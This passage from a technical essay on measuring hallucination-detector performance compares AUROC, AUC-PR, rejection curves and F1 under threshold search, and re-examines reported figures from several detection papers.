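The results for SelfCheckGPT show how much this matters. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, and annotators judged 1,908 sentences from them. They found 1,392 sentences at least partly inaccurate, a prevalence of 73%. The paper gives one AUC-PR with these non-factual sentences as the positive class and another with the factual ones:

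| Detector | AUC-PR, non-factual | AUC-PR, factual |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.730 | 0.270 |
| Token probabilities, average over the sentence | 0.832 | 0.540 |
| Token probabilities, least likely token | 0.875 | 0.505 |
| SelfCheckGPT, asking a language model | 0.934 | 0.671 |

The 0.934 and the 0.671 describe the same detector on the same sentences. They still differ after subtracting the baseline and dividing by the distance from the baseline to 1, which gives 0.76 and 0.55. The choice of class can also change which detector scores higher. Of the two probability scores, the least likely token is better for finding non-factual sentences and the average is better for finding factual ones. The same happens with the ten answers. If correct answers are the positive class and the ranking runs from the lowest score up, A's average precision is 0.897 and B's is 0.735, because B gives its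 lowest score to a hallucination. AUROC doesn't change when both the class and the direction are swapped.

*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski et al., 2025), a successor to SelfCheckGPT, breaks each sentence into separate facts, scores each fact against 20 further samples, and combines the fact scores into a score for the sentence. Sawczyn and colleagues also reran SelfCheckGPT with a newer language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and got an AUC-PR for hallucinated sentences of 0.936 on the GPT-3 passages but 0.469 on FavaMultiSamples, a new dataset where only 21.7% of sentences are hallucinated.

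The lower baseline explains some of that fall, but probably not all of it. With factual sentences as the positive class, SelfCheckGPT reaches 0.743 on the GPT-3 passages, where the baseline is 0.27. That baseline is close to the 0.217 for hallucinated sentences in the new dataset, so the new dataset looks harder too, although the datasets also differ in topics, passage lengths and the models that wrote the text.

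The best detector on FavaMultiSamples also depends on the class being detected. A version of FactSelfCheck that counts how many samples lack a fact has the highest AUC-PR for hallucinated sentences, 0.485 compared with 0.469 for SelfCheckGPT. For factual sentences, its AUC-PR is 0.802, which is below SelfCheckGPT's 0.884 and close to the 0.783 expected from random scores.

The effect of prevalence follows from the formula for precision:

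precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has a precision of 0.32/(0.32 + 0.06) = 0.84 if 40% of outputs are hallucinated, but only 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095) = 0.30 if 5% are. Its point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases. At every other point on the precision–recall curve except the start, precision also changes with the hallucination rate, so AUC-PR values from datasets or generators with different hallucination rates are not comparable.

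Prevalence can even change the order of two detectors. Suppose we copy each correct answer in the example until there are ten of it, or do the same with each hallucinated answer:

| Data | Prevalence | A: AUROC | B: AUROC | A: average precision | B: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of each correct answer | 0.06 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.587 | 0.766 |
| The original ten answers | 0.40 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.830 | 0.850 |
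| Ten copies of each hallucinated answer | 0.87 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.974 | 0.967 |

B is far ahead when hallucinations are rare, because A's early false alarm becomes ten, but A is slightly ahead when hallucinations are common.

AUROC stays the same here because copying answers doesn't change the distribution of scores within each class. A new dataset or generator usually does change it, so AUROCs from different datasets are not strictly comparable either. It is also safer to look at AUROC separately for each dataset, because pooling datasets can inflate it. Hallucination rates differ so much across the three datasets in *HalluScan* that a detector that used each dataset's rate as the score for all its outputs would have an AUROC of about 0.91 over all 600 outputs, but only 0.5 within each dataset.

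### Ties, interpolation and yes/no judges

When several outputs have the same score, a threshold flags all of them or none. On the ROC curve, a tied group containing both classes produces a diagonal segment, and the area under the curve counts each tied pair from opposite classes as half a correctly ranked pair. Average precision treats the whole group as a single step, using the precision after all of its outputs are flagged.

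Software that instead breaks ties by row order can give a badly wrong AUROC. Suppose a judge answers only yes or no and flags r1, r2, r3 and r5, the same four answers that detector A flags at a threshold of 1.4. The judge's AUROC is 0.792 with ties counted as half. Breaking ties by row order would give 0.958, because the example's table lists hallucinated answers first. Shuffling the rows and recomputing the AUROC is an easy test for this error.

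The trapezoidal rule, the other common way to compute the area under a precision–recall curve, joins neighboring points with straight lines. When no scores are tied, its result is close to average precision (0.811 versus 0.830 for A, and 0.842 versus 0.85 for B). When many are tied, the difference can be large. The judge has an average precision of 0.663, but the trapezoidal rule gives 0.80.

The extra area is an artifact. Software usually starts the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, so the rule draws a line from there down to the judge's recall of 0.75 and precision of 0.75. That line wrongly implies that the judge could reach a precision above 0.75 by flagging fewer answers. The judge's output doesn't show which of its four flags are more certain, so we could only drop some at random, which leaves precision at 0.75 on average.

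In the extreme case, a detector gives every output the same score. Its average precision equals the prevalence, but the trapezoidal rule gives it (1 + prevalence)/2. On FavaMultiSamples that would be 0.61, higher than any real detector in the paper. Sawczyn and colleagues warn that a constant score can have a high AUC-PR when they explain why AUC-PR for hallucinated sentences fell on that dataset as the number of samples rose from 1 to 20. They suggest that more samples improved calibration, but better calibration alone can't lower AUC-PR, which depends only on the order of the scores. Interpolation may be the better explanation. A single sample allows very few distinct scores, so if the calculation used trapezoids, the area would be inflated at first and shrink as more samples broke the ties.

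A yes/no judge gives a single point on the ROC plot rather than a curve. Joining that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives an area equal to the judge's balanced accuracy, here 0.792. That area is valid, but comparing it with the AUROC of a graded detector can mislead. The judge's 0.792 is higher than detector B's 0.75, yet B is better at the judge's recall. The judge flags three of the four hallucinated answers and raises one false alarm, while B can flag the same three with none.

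One remedy is to average several replies from the judge into a graded score, as SelfCheckGPT does. Another is to compare the two detectors at one fixed error rate.

### Which area to prefer

A common rule of thumb is to use precision–recall curves when one class is rare. Its usual source is Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot When Evaluating Binary Classifiers on Imbalanced Datasets*. The detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 illustrates their concern. It looks good on a ROC plot at any prevalence, but at 5% prevalence about seven in ten of its flags are false alarms, which a reader of the ROC plot may not notice.

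In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott and colleagues dispute the rule. They derive formulas like the two above and conclude that the areas differ in which mistakes they weight most, so imbalance alone is no reason to prefer AUC-PR. They add that weighting the top of the list can favor improvements for groups where positive cases are common, at the expense of groups where they are rare. For a hallucination detector, that could mean improving on topics where the model often errs while neglecting those where it seldom does.

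I find no real conflict between the two papers on the mathematics. As Saito and Rehmsmeier point out, a ROC curve doesn't show how many flags will be wrong, and anyone who has to work through the flags needs to know that. But McDermott and colleagues are right that this limitation doesn't settle which detector is better.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raises a separate objection to AUROC itself. He assumes that users know how serious a miss and a false alarm are for them and always choose the threshold that minimizes their loss. He shows that AUROC then amounts to an average loss over a range of possible severities, with weights that depend on the detector's own scores. Comparing two detectors by AUROC would therefore mean judging each under different assumptions about how serious the errors are, although that depends on the user, not the detector.

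Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that AUROC's inconsistency across detectors comes from assuming the best threshold is always chosen. If the threshold is instead drawn at random from the scores, AUROC means the same thing for every detector.

In the ten-answer example, we can flag the top 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all 10 answers, and count the misses and false alarms each time. Over these 11 cut-offs, a perfect ranking makes 31 errors in total, and each wrongly ordered pair adds two. Detector A makes 39 errors, an average of 3.5 per cut-off, and B makes 43, an average of 3.9. AUROC therefore measures average performance over all cut-offs, rather than over ones chosen for a purpose. This is coherent, as the reply claims, but it doesn't tell a user how well a detector will perform at a well-chosen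 threshold. B has the worse average, but it makes only one error when three answers are flagged, while A makes at least two at every cut-off.

Recent papers on hallucination detection rarely go into this dispute:

- Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compare 22 detection methods on six datasets and choose AUROC because it needs no threshold and does not depend on class balance, which varies between their datasets.
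- Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, choose AUROC because other benchmarks use it.
- Sawczyn and colleagues choose AUC-PR so that their results match the procedure for SelfCheckGPT.
- Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, report both and value AUC-PR for imbalanced data, where correct answers may outnumber hallucinations. By their own preferred labels, hallucinations are the majority in eight of their twelve combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

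The AUC-PR figures in that last paper also show why a paper has to state its positive class. For one model and dataset, one set of labels marks 92% of answers as hallucinated, and perplexity has an AUROC of 0.852 but an AUC-PR of 0.664. If hallucinated answers are the positive class, a ranking with that AUROC can't have an AUC-PR so far below the baseline of 0.92. The two calculations probably used different positive classes or score directions. None of the AUROCs in the full tables is below 0.5, even for detectors close to chance, which suggests that someone reversed the scores wherever that raised the AUROC.

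Reporting both areas has no downside as long as the prevalence and the positive class are given too. When the two areas rank the detectors differently, as they do for A and B, the curves show where one detector outperforms the other.

### Rejection curves

A third measure, the area under the rejection–accuracy curve (AURAC), suits systems that withhold doubtful answers. An evaluator rejects the most suspicious answers first and, after each rejection, computes the share of the remaining answers that are correct. AURAC is the average of these shares. Farquhar and colleagues report it alongside AUROC for semantic entropy.

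Rejecting from none to nine of the ten answers gives A an AURAC of 0.811 and B an AURAC of 0.642. The gap is so wide because the last answer B keeps is r4, a hallucination, so B's accuracy falls to 0 at the end of the curve. AURAC gives heavy weight to the answers ranked least suspicious, unlike average precision, which emphasizes those ranked most suspicious.

AURAC's baseline is the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers, here 0.6. A poor detector on a model that is right 90% of the time will have a higher AURAC than a good detector on a model that is right half the time. AURAC is therefore useful only for comparing detectors on the same answers.

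### When the labels are wrong

All these areas treat the labels as the truth. Wrong labels do limited harm to a comparison if they have nothing to do with the scores. Let *a* be the share of answers labeled hallucinated that really are, and *b* the share of answers labeled correct that really are. If the errors are independent of the scores once we know the true class, then on average

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1)

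If 90% of the labels in each group are right, A's 0.833 falls to 0.767 and B's 0.75 falls to 0.70. Both move toward 0.5 and the gap narrows, but A stays ahead. Santilli and colleagues also formally distinguish random errors, which add noise without favoring any detector, from errors that correlate with a detector's scores and so bias the ranking.

A single wrong label can illustrate the second kind of error. Suppose r5 is a correct but wordy answer, and a labeling method biased against wordy answers marks it as hallucinated. Detector A ranked r5 third, so its AUROC rises from 0.833 to 0.92. Detector B ranked it fifth, so its AUROC rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. If A is also biased against wordy answers, its AUROC rose because it shares the labeling method's bias.

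This happens in practice because many benchmarks label answers by word overlap. ROUGE-L, originally a measure for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in an answer and a reference. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words and the share of the reference's words that this sequence covers. Researchers then choose a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5, and label every answer that scores below it as hallucinated. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". The model answers with a twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives the year 1813. Only one word matches, so the answer gets an F1 of 0.15 and is labelled hallucinated. In another example, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". Half the words match, so the wrong answer scores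 0.5 and passes as correct at a cut-off of 0.3.

Santilli and colleagues tested seven such labeling methods with eight kinds of detection score, four datasets and four language models, and had four people judge each of 450 answers. The people agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 to 0.86, and a language model acting as judge agreed with them almost as well, at 0.80 to 0.85. ROUGE-L's agreement with them was about 0.46 with a cut-off of 0.1 and 0.2 with a cut-off of 0.3, and there was none with 0.5, a cut-off that several earlier papers had used. A measure that needs no threshold for the detector can therefore still depend on a badly chosen threshold for labeling the answers.

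They traced much of the bias to length. ROUGE-L penalizes long answers. So does a common detection score, the negative probability of the whole answer, whose rank correlation with length has a magnitude of 0.9. When length itself was used as a score, it did about as well as real detectors under most word-overlap labels but came last under a judge's labels. Switching to the judge's labels also changed how the detectors ranked.

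Janiak and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. They had two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions from three datasets, each with about 3,600 to 4,200 questions. They then labeled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge. These are some of the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, when its prompt contained no example answers:

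| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length outperforms every real detector. Among the six detectors in the main comparison, semantic entropy ranks fourth with ROUGE-L labels and first with the judge's labels. The paper's most quoted figure, a 45.9% drop, refers to the fall in perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the difference by the lower number; dividing by the starting value of 0.852 gives a drop of 31.5%. Relative to chance, an AUROC of 0.5, the loss is larger than either percentage, because perplexity loses about three quarters of its advantage.

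Changing the labels also changed the prevalence on these answers from 92.2% to 61.0%, which alone would have shifted any AUC-PR. The effect on AUROC varied widely. For Llama with the same kind of prompt, average AUROC rose slightly with the judge's labels, from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy.

The evidence that the judge is right is weaker than the paper implies. Three people checked 200 answers, and their verdicts agreed much better with the judge than with ROUGE-L. But the researchers had picked answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the check can't show how often either is wrong overall. The published table also gives both methods a recall of 0.957 against the human labels. That is impossible if the methods disagreed on every answer, because only one of them would have caught each hallucination and their recalls would add up to 1. Santilli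 and colleagues provide better support for using a judge, based on 450 answers, but warn that using the same language model both as judge and within the detector could bring back shared errors.

Accurate labels don't help if a benchmark's wording reveals which answers are hallucinated. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of their six datasets put a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt, where a detector can pick up differences in wording. To measure this, they compared the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, without using a language model, and reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four. This result is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because their formula requires specifying in advance which answer is hallucinated, and a real detector doesn't have that information.

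A rerun of their own detector, DRIFT, is more convincing. DRIFT is a trained probe that uses changes in a model's activations between layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The second task may also be harder, so leaked wording may not explain the whole drop, but the 0.96 clearly doesn't carry over to answers a model writes itself.

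Two of the datasets contain freely written answers. On one of them, HaluBench, DRIFT and an older probe, SAPLMA, both score 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and average 0.88 over twelve models. On the other, RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved passages and experts label the results, they score 0.47 and 0.46, no better than guessing. The paper states that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table includes one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. It also says the word comparison performs at chance on freely written answers, but the table gives it 0.77 on HaluBench. Surface wording may therefore explain part of the probes' high scores on HaluBench too, although both score 0.14 higher than the word comparison.

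## Why searching for the best threshold flatters a detector

AUROC and AUC-PR compare detectors without a threshold, but someone who has to flag answers also wants to know how many of the flags will be right. This requires measuring accuracy or F1 at a particular threshold. Using the same threshold for every detector is unfair when their scores are on different scales, so a common solution is to use the threshold at which each detector does best.

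### The search

The procedure is short:

1. Sort the answers by score, the most suspicious first.
2. Put a candidate threshold between each pair of neighboring scores that differ. Add one above the highest score, which flags nothing, and one below the lowest, which flags everything.
3. Compute the accuracy or F1 at each candidate.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest value.

Nothing is lost by trying only one threshold per gap, because all thresholds within a gap flag the same answers. Ten different scores give eleven candidates:

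| Answers flagged | A: F1 | A: accuracy | B: F1 | B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.7 | **0.857** | **0.9** |
| 4 | **0.750** | 0.8 | 0.750 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.727 | 0.7 | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.615 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.3 |
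| 10 | 0.571 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.4 |

Detector A's best F1 is 0.75, at a threshold between 1.1 and 1.4 nats, and detector B's is 0.857, at a threshold between 0.95 and 0.97. Searching for the best threshold therefore changes which detector scores higher, because at a shared threshold of 0.5, A had an F1 of 0.667 and B had 0.571.

The search has an advantage over the shared cut-off because it uses only the order of the scores, so the detectors' different scales don't matter. But it also uses the labels of the same ten answers on which F1 is computed. B's 0.857 is the best F1 that any threshold could achieve on those answers, and finding that threshold requires the labels, which a user with new answers doesn't have.

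### What a worthless score gains

The effect is clearest when the score contains no information, such as a random number for each output. Suppose half of *n* outputs are hallucinated. This score would be right 50% of the time on new data at any threshold, but the best threshold found by the search is right more often than that on the data used to find it.

Start by flagging nothing, which is right for the *n*/2 correct outputs. Then flag the outputs one at a time from the top of the list, adding 1 to a running count for each hallucinated output and subtracting 1 for each correct one. At every step,

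accuracy = 1/2 + count/*n*

so the best accuracy is 1/2 plus the highest value of the count divided by *n*. Because the order is random, the count is a random walk that starts at 0 and ends at 0. It can't have a highest value below 0, so the search never returns less than 50%, and any lucky run of hallucinated outputs near the top pushes the result above that.

With six outputs, the count reaches 1 with probability 0.75, 2 with probability 0.30 and 3 with probability 0.05, according to a table in *Finite sampling inequalities* (2015). The count's highest value averages 1.1, the sum of these probabilities, so the expected best accuracy is 0.5 + 1.1/6, or 68.3%.

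The general formula comes from a method called the reflection principle, which *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary* (2025) applies to the same kind of walk. Take any order in which the count reaches some value *a*. From the first time it does so, swap every later step, so that +1 becomes −1 and the reverse. The count now ends at 2*a* instead of 0. Every walk that ends at 2*a* must pass through *a* on the way, so the swap pairs each walk that reaches *a* with exactly one that ends at 2*a*. The latter have *n*/2 + *a* upward steps, and there are C(*n*, *n*/2 + *a*) of them, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Therefore

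P(highest count ≥ *a*) = C(*n*, *n*/2 + *a*) / C(*n*, *n*/2)

Adding this up over *a* = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average highest count. All the C(*n*, *k*) for a given *n* add up to 2^*n*, and the sum here covers half of what remains after removing the middle one. The result is

expected best accuracy = 1/2 + (2^*n* / C(*n*, *n*/2) − 1) / (2*n*)

| Outputs | Expected best accuracy of a worthless score |
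|---|---|
| 20 | 61.7% |
| 100 | 55.8% |
| 400 | 53.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% |

For large *n*, the gain is roughly 0.63/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many outputs.

The results in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) can be used to check the formula. The paper compares detectors on three models and four datasets, with up to 400 answers per dataset, about half of them hallucinated. The answers to be judged came from the datasets, but one detector, EigenScore, measured the spread of new answers sampled from the question alone. Its scores therefore contained almost no information about the dataset answers, and its AUROCs were close to chance, between 0.433 and 0.529.

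Its accuracies look slightly better, ranging from 50.3% to 56.0%. They average 53.4%, close to the 53.0% that the formula gives for a worthless score and 400 outputs. Aiersilan chose the threshold that maximizes recall minus the false-alarm rate, which also maximizes accuracy when the classes are balanced. The paper doesn't mention separate data for this step, and all twelve accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 400, which suggests that the search and the evaluation used the same outputs. This doesn't affect the paper's main finding, because its trained probes used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and still reached at least 80%.

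Searching for the best threshold can also inflate the measured performance of a test that works. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect. In samples of 100 participants, the threshold that looked best ranged from 2 to 21 points, and the search overstated recall by 6.4 percentage points. In samples of 1,000, the threshold ranged from 5 to 11 and the overstatement was 1.8 percentage points. A threshold of 8, fixed in advance, gave estimates that on average matched the values for the whole population.

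A detector that separates the classes perfectly gains nothing from a threshold search on the test data, because it has no errors that a lucky threshold could remove. Weak detectors tend to gain the most, so the search can make the gap between a good detector and a bad one look smaller than it is.

### More choices, more gain

The gain also depends on the number of possible thresholds. A judge that answers only yes or no has three, which flag nothing, the answers it rejects, or everything. If a worthless judge rejects a random half of 100 outputs, its expected best accuracy is 52.0%, compared with 55.8% for a worthless score with 100 different values. Searching on the test data therefore gives the finer-grained detector an advantage of almost four points, even though both are worthless.

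Authors often choose more than the threshold by looking at the results. For example, someone who isn't sure whether high scores or low scores indicate hallucination might try both directions and keep the better one. For 100 outputs, trying both raises the expected best accuracy of a worthless score from 55.8% to 58.2%. *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (2011) traces the formula for this two-sided case to a 1952 paper by Gnedenko and Korolyuk.

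Choosing among prompts and layers inflates the measured accuracy further. If someone tries ten unrelated worthless scores on the same 100 outputs, each with its own best threshold, the best one has an expected accuracy of 61.3%. Ten prompts or ten neighboring layers of one model give similar scores, so the inflation is smaller, though it doesn't disappear.

Choosing a layer on test data can inflate a result even if the measure needs no threshold. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) looked at 36 combinations of model, starting weights and dataset for brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the best layer's result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In nine of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's final output when chosen on test data, but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the final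 output.

Probes for hallucination can be much less sensitive to this. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes for three models on three datasets of about 4,100 to 20,000 examples. The layer that turned out best had an average AUROC of 0.952, while always using the middle layer gave 0.941. Averaging the predictions of probes at five layers, chosen using only the training data, gave 0.954. With a strong signal and thousands of examples, a lucky choice of layer can raise the score only slightly. Aiersilan also reports each probe at its best layer, but out of 29 or 33 layers and with test sets of only about 80 answers, so luck can raise those scores more.

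### The F1 of flagging everything

F1 has a second flaw that more data can't fix. A detector that flags every output has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence *p*, so

F1 of flagging everything = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

This F1 is 0.57 at a prevalence of 0.4, as in the ten-answer example, and 0.84 at 0.73, as in the GPT-3 passages used to test SelfCheckGPT. A reader who sees an F1 of 0.84 without the prevalence could easily mistake it for a good result.

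For a worthless score, flagging everything is also the best policy, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove. Suppose *a* of the *n* outputs are hallucinated and the detector flags *c* outputs at random. On average, *cp* of the flags are hits, so the expected F1 is

2*cp* / (*a* + *c*)

This expected F1 rises with *c*, because each extra flag increases the numerator by a larger proportion than the denominator. Flagging three of the ten answers at random gives an expected F1 of 0.34, and flagging all ten gives 0.57. A search that includes the lowest threshold, which flags every answer, can therefore never return an F1 below 2*p*/(1 + *p*), whatever scores the detector assigns.

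Accuracy also has a floor, because a search can always find a threshold that gives every output the more common label. But F1's floor depends on which class is positive, and maximizing F1 favors flagging even when hallucinations are rare. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a system that tags biomedical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If the system lost the features that predict a rare label, the threshold with the best F1 for that label would attach it to articles frequently, although it applies to hardly any of them.

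One detector in Aiersilan's results checks whether five sampled answers are word-for-word identical. They rarely are, so nearly every answer gets the same score. Truthful answers are the positive class in this paper. On FEVER, the detector has an F1 of 0.678 and an accuracy of 0.513 with two of the models, exactly what it would get by calling every answer truthful if 51.3% of them were truthful. With the third model, its F1 is 0.010 and its accuracy 0.490, so it must have called almost every answer hallucinated. All three AUROCs are between 0.500 and 0.502, so the detector performs at about chance level with every model, despite the large difference in F1.

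### Three detectors with identical results

The same arithmetic can expose a detector that made no real decisions. In a results table from 2024, Valentin and colleagues give these figures for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions:

| Detector | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the answer contradicts itself | 0.8157 | 0.6888 |
| Asking whether the answer contradicts known facts | 0.8157 | 0.6888 |
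| Inverse perplexity | 0.8157 | 0.6888 |
| Stated confidence | 0.8143 | 0.7350 |
| P(True) | 0.8263 | 0.7490 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.8614 | 0.8011 |

Three quite different methods have the same accuracy, 0.6888, and the same F1 score, 0.8157, to four decimal places. A detector that labels every answer positive would produce exactly these figures if the share of positive answers were 0.6888, because its accuracy would equal that share and its F1 score would be 2 × 0.6888/1.6888.

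The paper codes correct answers as 1 and hallucinated ones as 0. If its F1 treats 1 as the positive class, as is usual, the three detectors called every answer correct and flagged no hallucinations. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't state it, but it is hard to find another explanation for the match. The detectors' scores weren't identical, because the mean squared errors of their probabilities differ, but they must all have fallen on the same side of the threshold.

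That doesn't fit a threshold at the median score, which is what the paper's "50th percentile" would usually mean, because such a threshold would call only about half the answers correct. Since 68.88% of the answers are correct, any detector using it would also misclassify at least 18.88% of all answers, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 81.1%. Yet the paper's combination of several scores reaches 85.93%. Unless a great many scores were tied, the figures make sense only if "50th percentile" means a probability of 0.5.

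When Valentin and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test with six detectors on each of three other language models, nine of the eighteen results had an F1 of 0.8151 and an accuracy of 0.6879, which also satisfy the formula. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, four of the eighteen had an F1 of 0.0000 and an accuracy of 0.6145. Those detectors apparently labeled every answer hallucinated. In both cases every answer got the more common label, but F1 was above 0.8 on TriviaQA and zero on BIG-bench.

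Nobody searched for a threshold here, so the problem comes from F1 itself. F1 also affects the ranking, because stated confidence is right about 4.6 percentage points more often than the three detectors that give everything the same label, yet its F1 is slightly lower. Even SelfCheckGPT's F1 of 0.8614 is less impressive next to a baseline of 0.8157.

### Best F1 beside the threshold-free measures

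*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best F1 over all thresholds together with AUROC and AUC-PR, so the three can be compared. Its dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 "entities", the paper's term for short pieces of text such as a name, a date or a verb. GPT-4o labeled the entities using an existing set of fact-checked statements, and the researchers then verified the labels. About 15% of the entities are hallucinated.

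The five detectors all score individual tokens and average the scores over each entity. Likelihood uses the probability of the token, and entropy uses how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) considers the ten most likely alternatives and uses an entailment model to see which of them contradict the chosen token. SAR weights each token by its importance to the sentence's meaning, and Focus looks only at keywords and passes doubt on from earlier tokens to later ones. These are the results with Llama3-8B supplying the probabilities:

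| Detector | AUROC | AUC-PR | Best F1 | Precision at best F1 | Recall at best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 0.784 | 0.404 | 0.484 | 0.384 | 0.658 |
| SAR | 0.672 | 0.269 | 0.344 | 0.261 | 0.505 |
| CCP | 0.565 | 0.247 | 0.261 | 0.150 | 1.000 |
| Entropy | 0.571 | 0.180 | 0.278 | 0.166 | 0.860 |
| Likelihood | 0.568 | 0.168 | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.742 |
| Flagging everything | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.261 | 0.150 | 1.000 |

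Focus ranks first and SAR second on all three measures. The other three detectors have nearly the same AUROC. Their order from best to worst is CCP, entropy, likelihood by AUC-PR, and the reverse by best F1. Focus's AUC-PR is 2.4 times that of the weakest detector, while its best F1 is only 1.9 times the lowest value, partly because F1 has a higher floor.

For 16 of the 17 language models in the study, CCP's best F1 is the same as the F1 from flagging everything. For the other, phi-2, it is 0.266, which is hardly any better. Best F1 therefore doesn't reflect CCP's ranking ability, even though CCP's AUC-PR is well above the baseline of 0.15.

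Ties probably explain much of this. CCP's formula gives a score of exactly 0 to any token that none of the ten alternatives contradicts. If most entities score 0, the search can only set the threshold among the few that don't or flag everything. With phi-2, the best threshold catches 27% of the hallucinated entities at a precision of 0.26, which is consistent with this explanation. CCP's AUC-PR benefits from the hallucinated entities it ranks near the top of the list. If the researchers computed the area with straight lines between points, the ties would also have inflated it, so CCP's third place is also open to doubt.

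With so many entities, a lucky threshold adds little to these F1 values, but the search still affects how we interpret them. Yeh and colleagues conclude that likelihood, entropy and CCP "over-predict" hallucinations, because their precision is close to the overall hallucination rate and their recall is high. Lipton and colleagues' proof suggests that the search may partly explain this, because maximizing F1 selects a threshold that flags nearly everything when a score contains little information. A higher threshold would make the same detector flag far fewer entities, so the over-prediction comes from the choice of threshold as much as from the detector.

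Their comparison of biographies with few and many hallucinations has a similar problem. They report that every detector does poorly when fewer than 10% of the entities are hallucinated, with a best F1 of around 0.2. Flagging every entity would give an F1 of at most 0.18 on those biographies, and a higher F1 on biographies with more hallucinations. Some of the improvement at higher rates would therefore appear even if the detectors were no better at telling hallucinated entities from the rest.

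### Best F1 as an upper bound

Yeh and colleagues do state that their F1 is the optimum over all thresholds. Such labeling is the main defense of the practice, since a figure presented as the best possible isn't offered as a prediction of what a user will get. *CRAFTIIF* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in time series, calls this figure "oracle F1" and uses it for diagnosis. The detector sets its own threshold without seeing the labels, and the oracle value is computed only afterward. If the detector's actual F1 is close to the oracle value, the threshold is fine. If it is far below, the scores separate the classes but the threshold is in the wrong place. If the oracle value itself is low, no threshold would give a good F1 with those scores.

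Oracle F1 is useful to anyone developing a detector. Detector B has an F1 of 0.571 at a cut-off of 0.5 and an oracle F1 of 0.857, so the sensible next step is to move the threshold rather than discard the detector. Whether an oracle F1 is low depends on the F1 from flagging everything, which rises with prevalence. An oracle F1 of 0.84 would be an excellent result at a prevalence of 0.05 but a failure at 0.73, where flagging everything also scores about 0.84.

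The bound also holds only for the same data and the same scoring rule. On one dataset in *CRAFTIIF*, the detector's actual F1 of 0.641 exceeds its oracle F1 of 0.527 because the actual F1 was computed with a more generous rule, which gives credit for a whole anomalous stretch when the detector finds part of it. Under that rule, the oracle F1 is 0.887. F1 on new data can also exceed the bound if the new examples are easier.

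A higher bound doesn't show that a detector will do better in use, because it doesn't account for how hard the right threshold is to find. Detector B reaches 0.857 only with a threshold between 0.95 and 0.97, a range that can't be identified from B's scores without labels. Several evaluations, including *HalluScan*, Bouchard and Chauhan, and *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026), therefore choose the threshold on one set of labeled answers and report results on another.

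## Comparing decisions with thresholds set on separate data

An evaluator who wants to report flags needs a rule that sets the threshold without using the labels of the outputs it will be applied to. Five such rules are common, and they differ mainly in which labels a future user would need.

| Rule | Labels a user would need |
|---|---|
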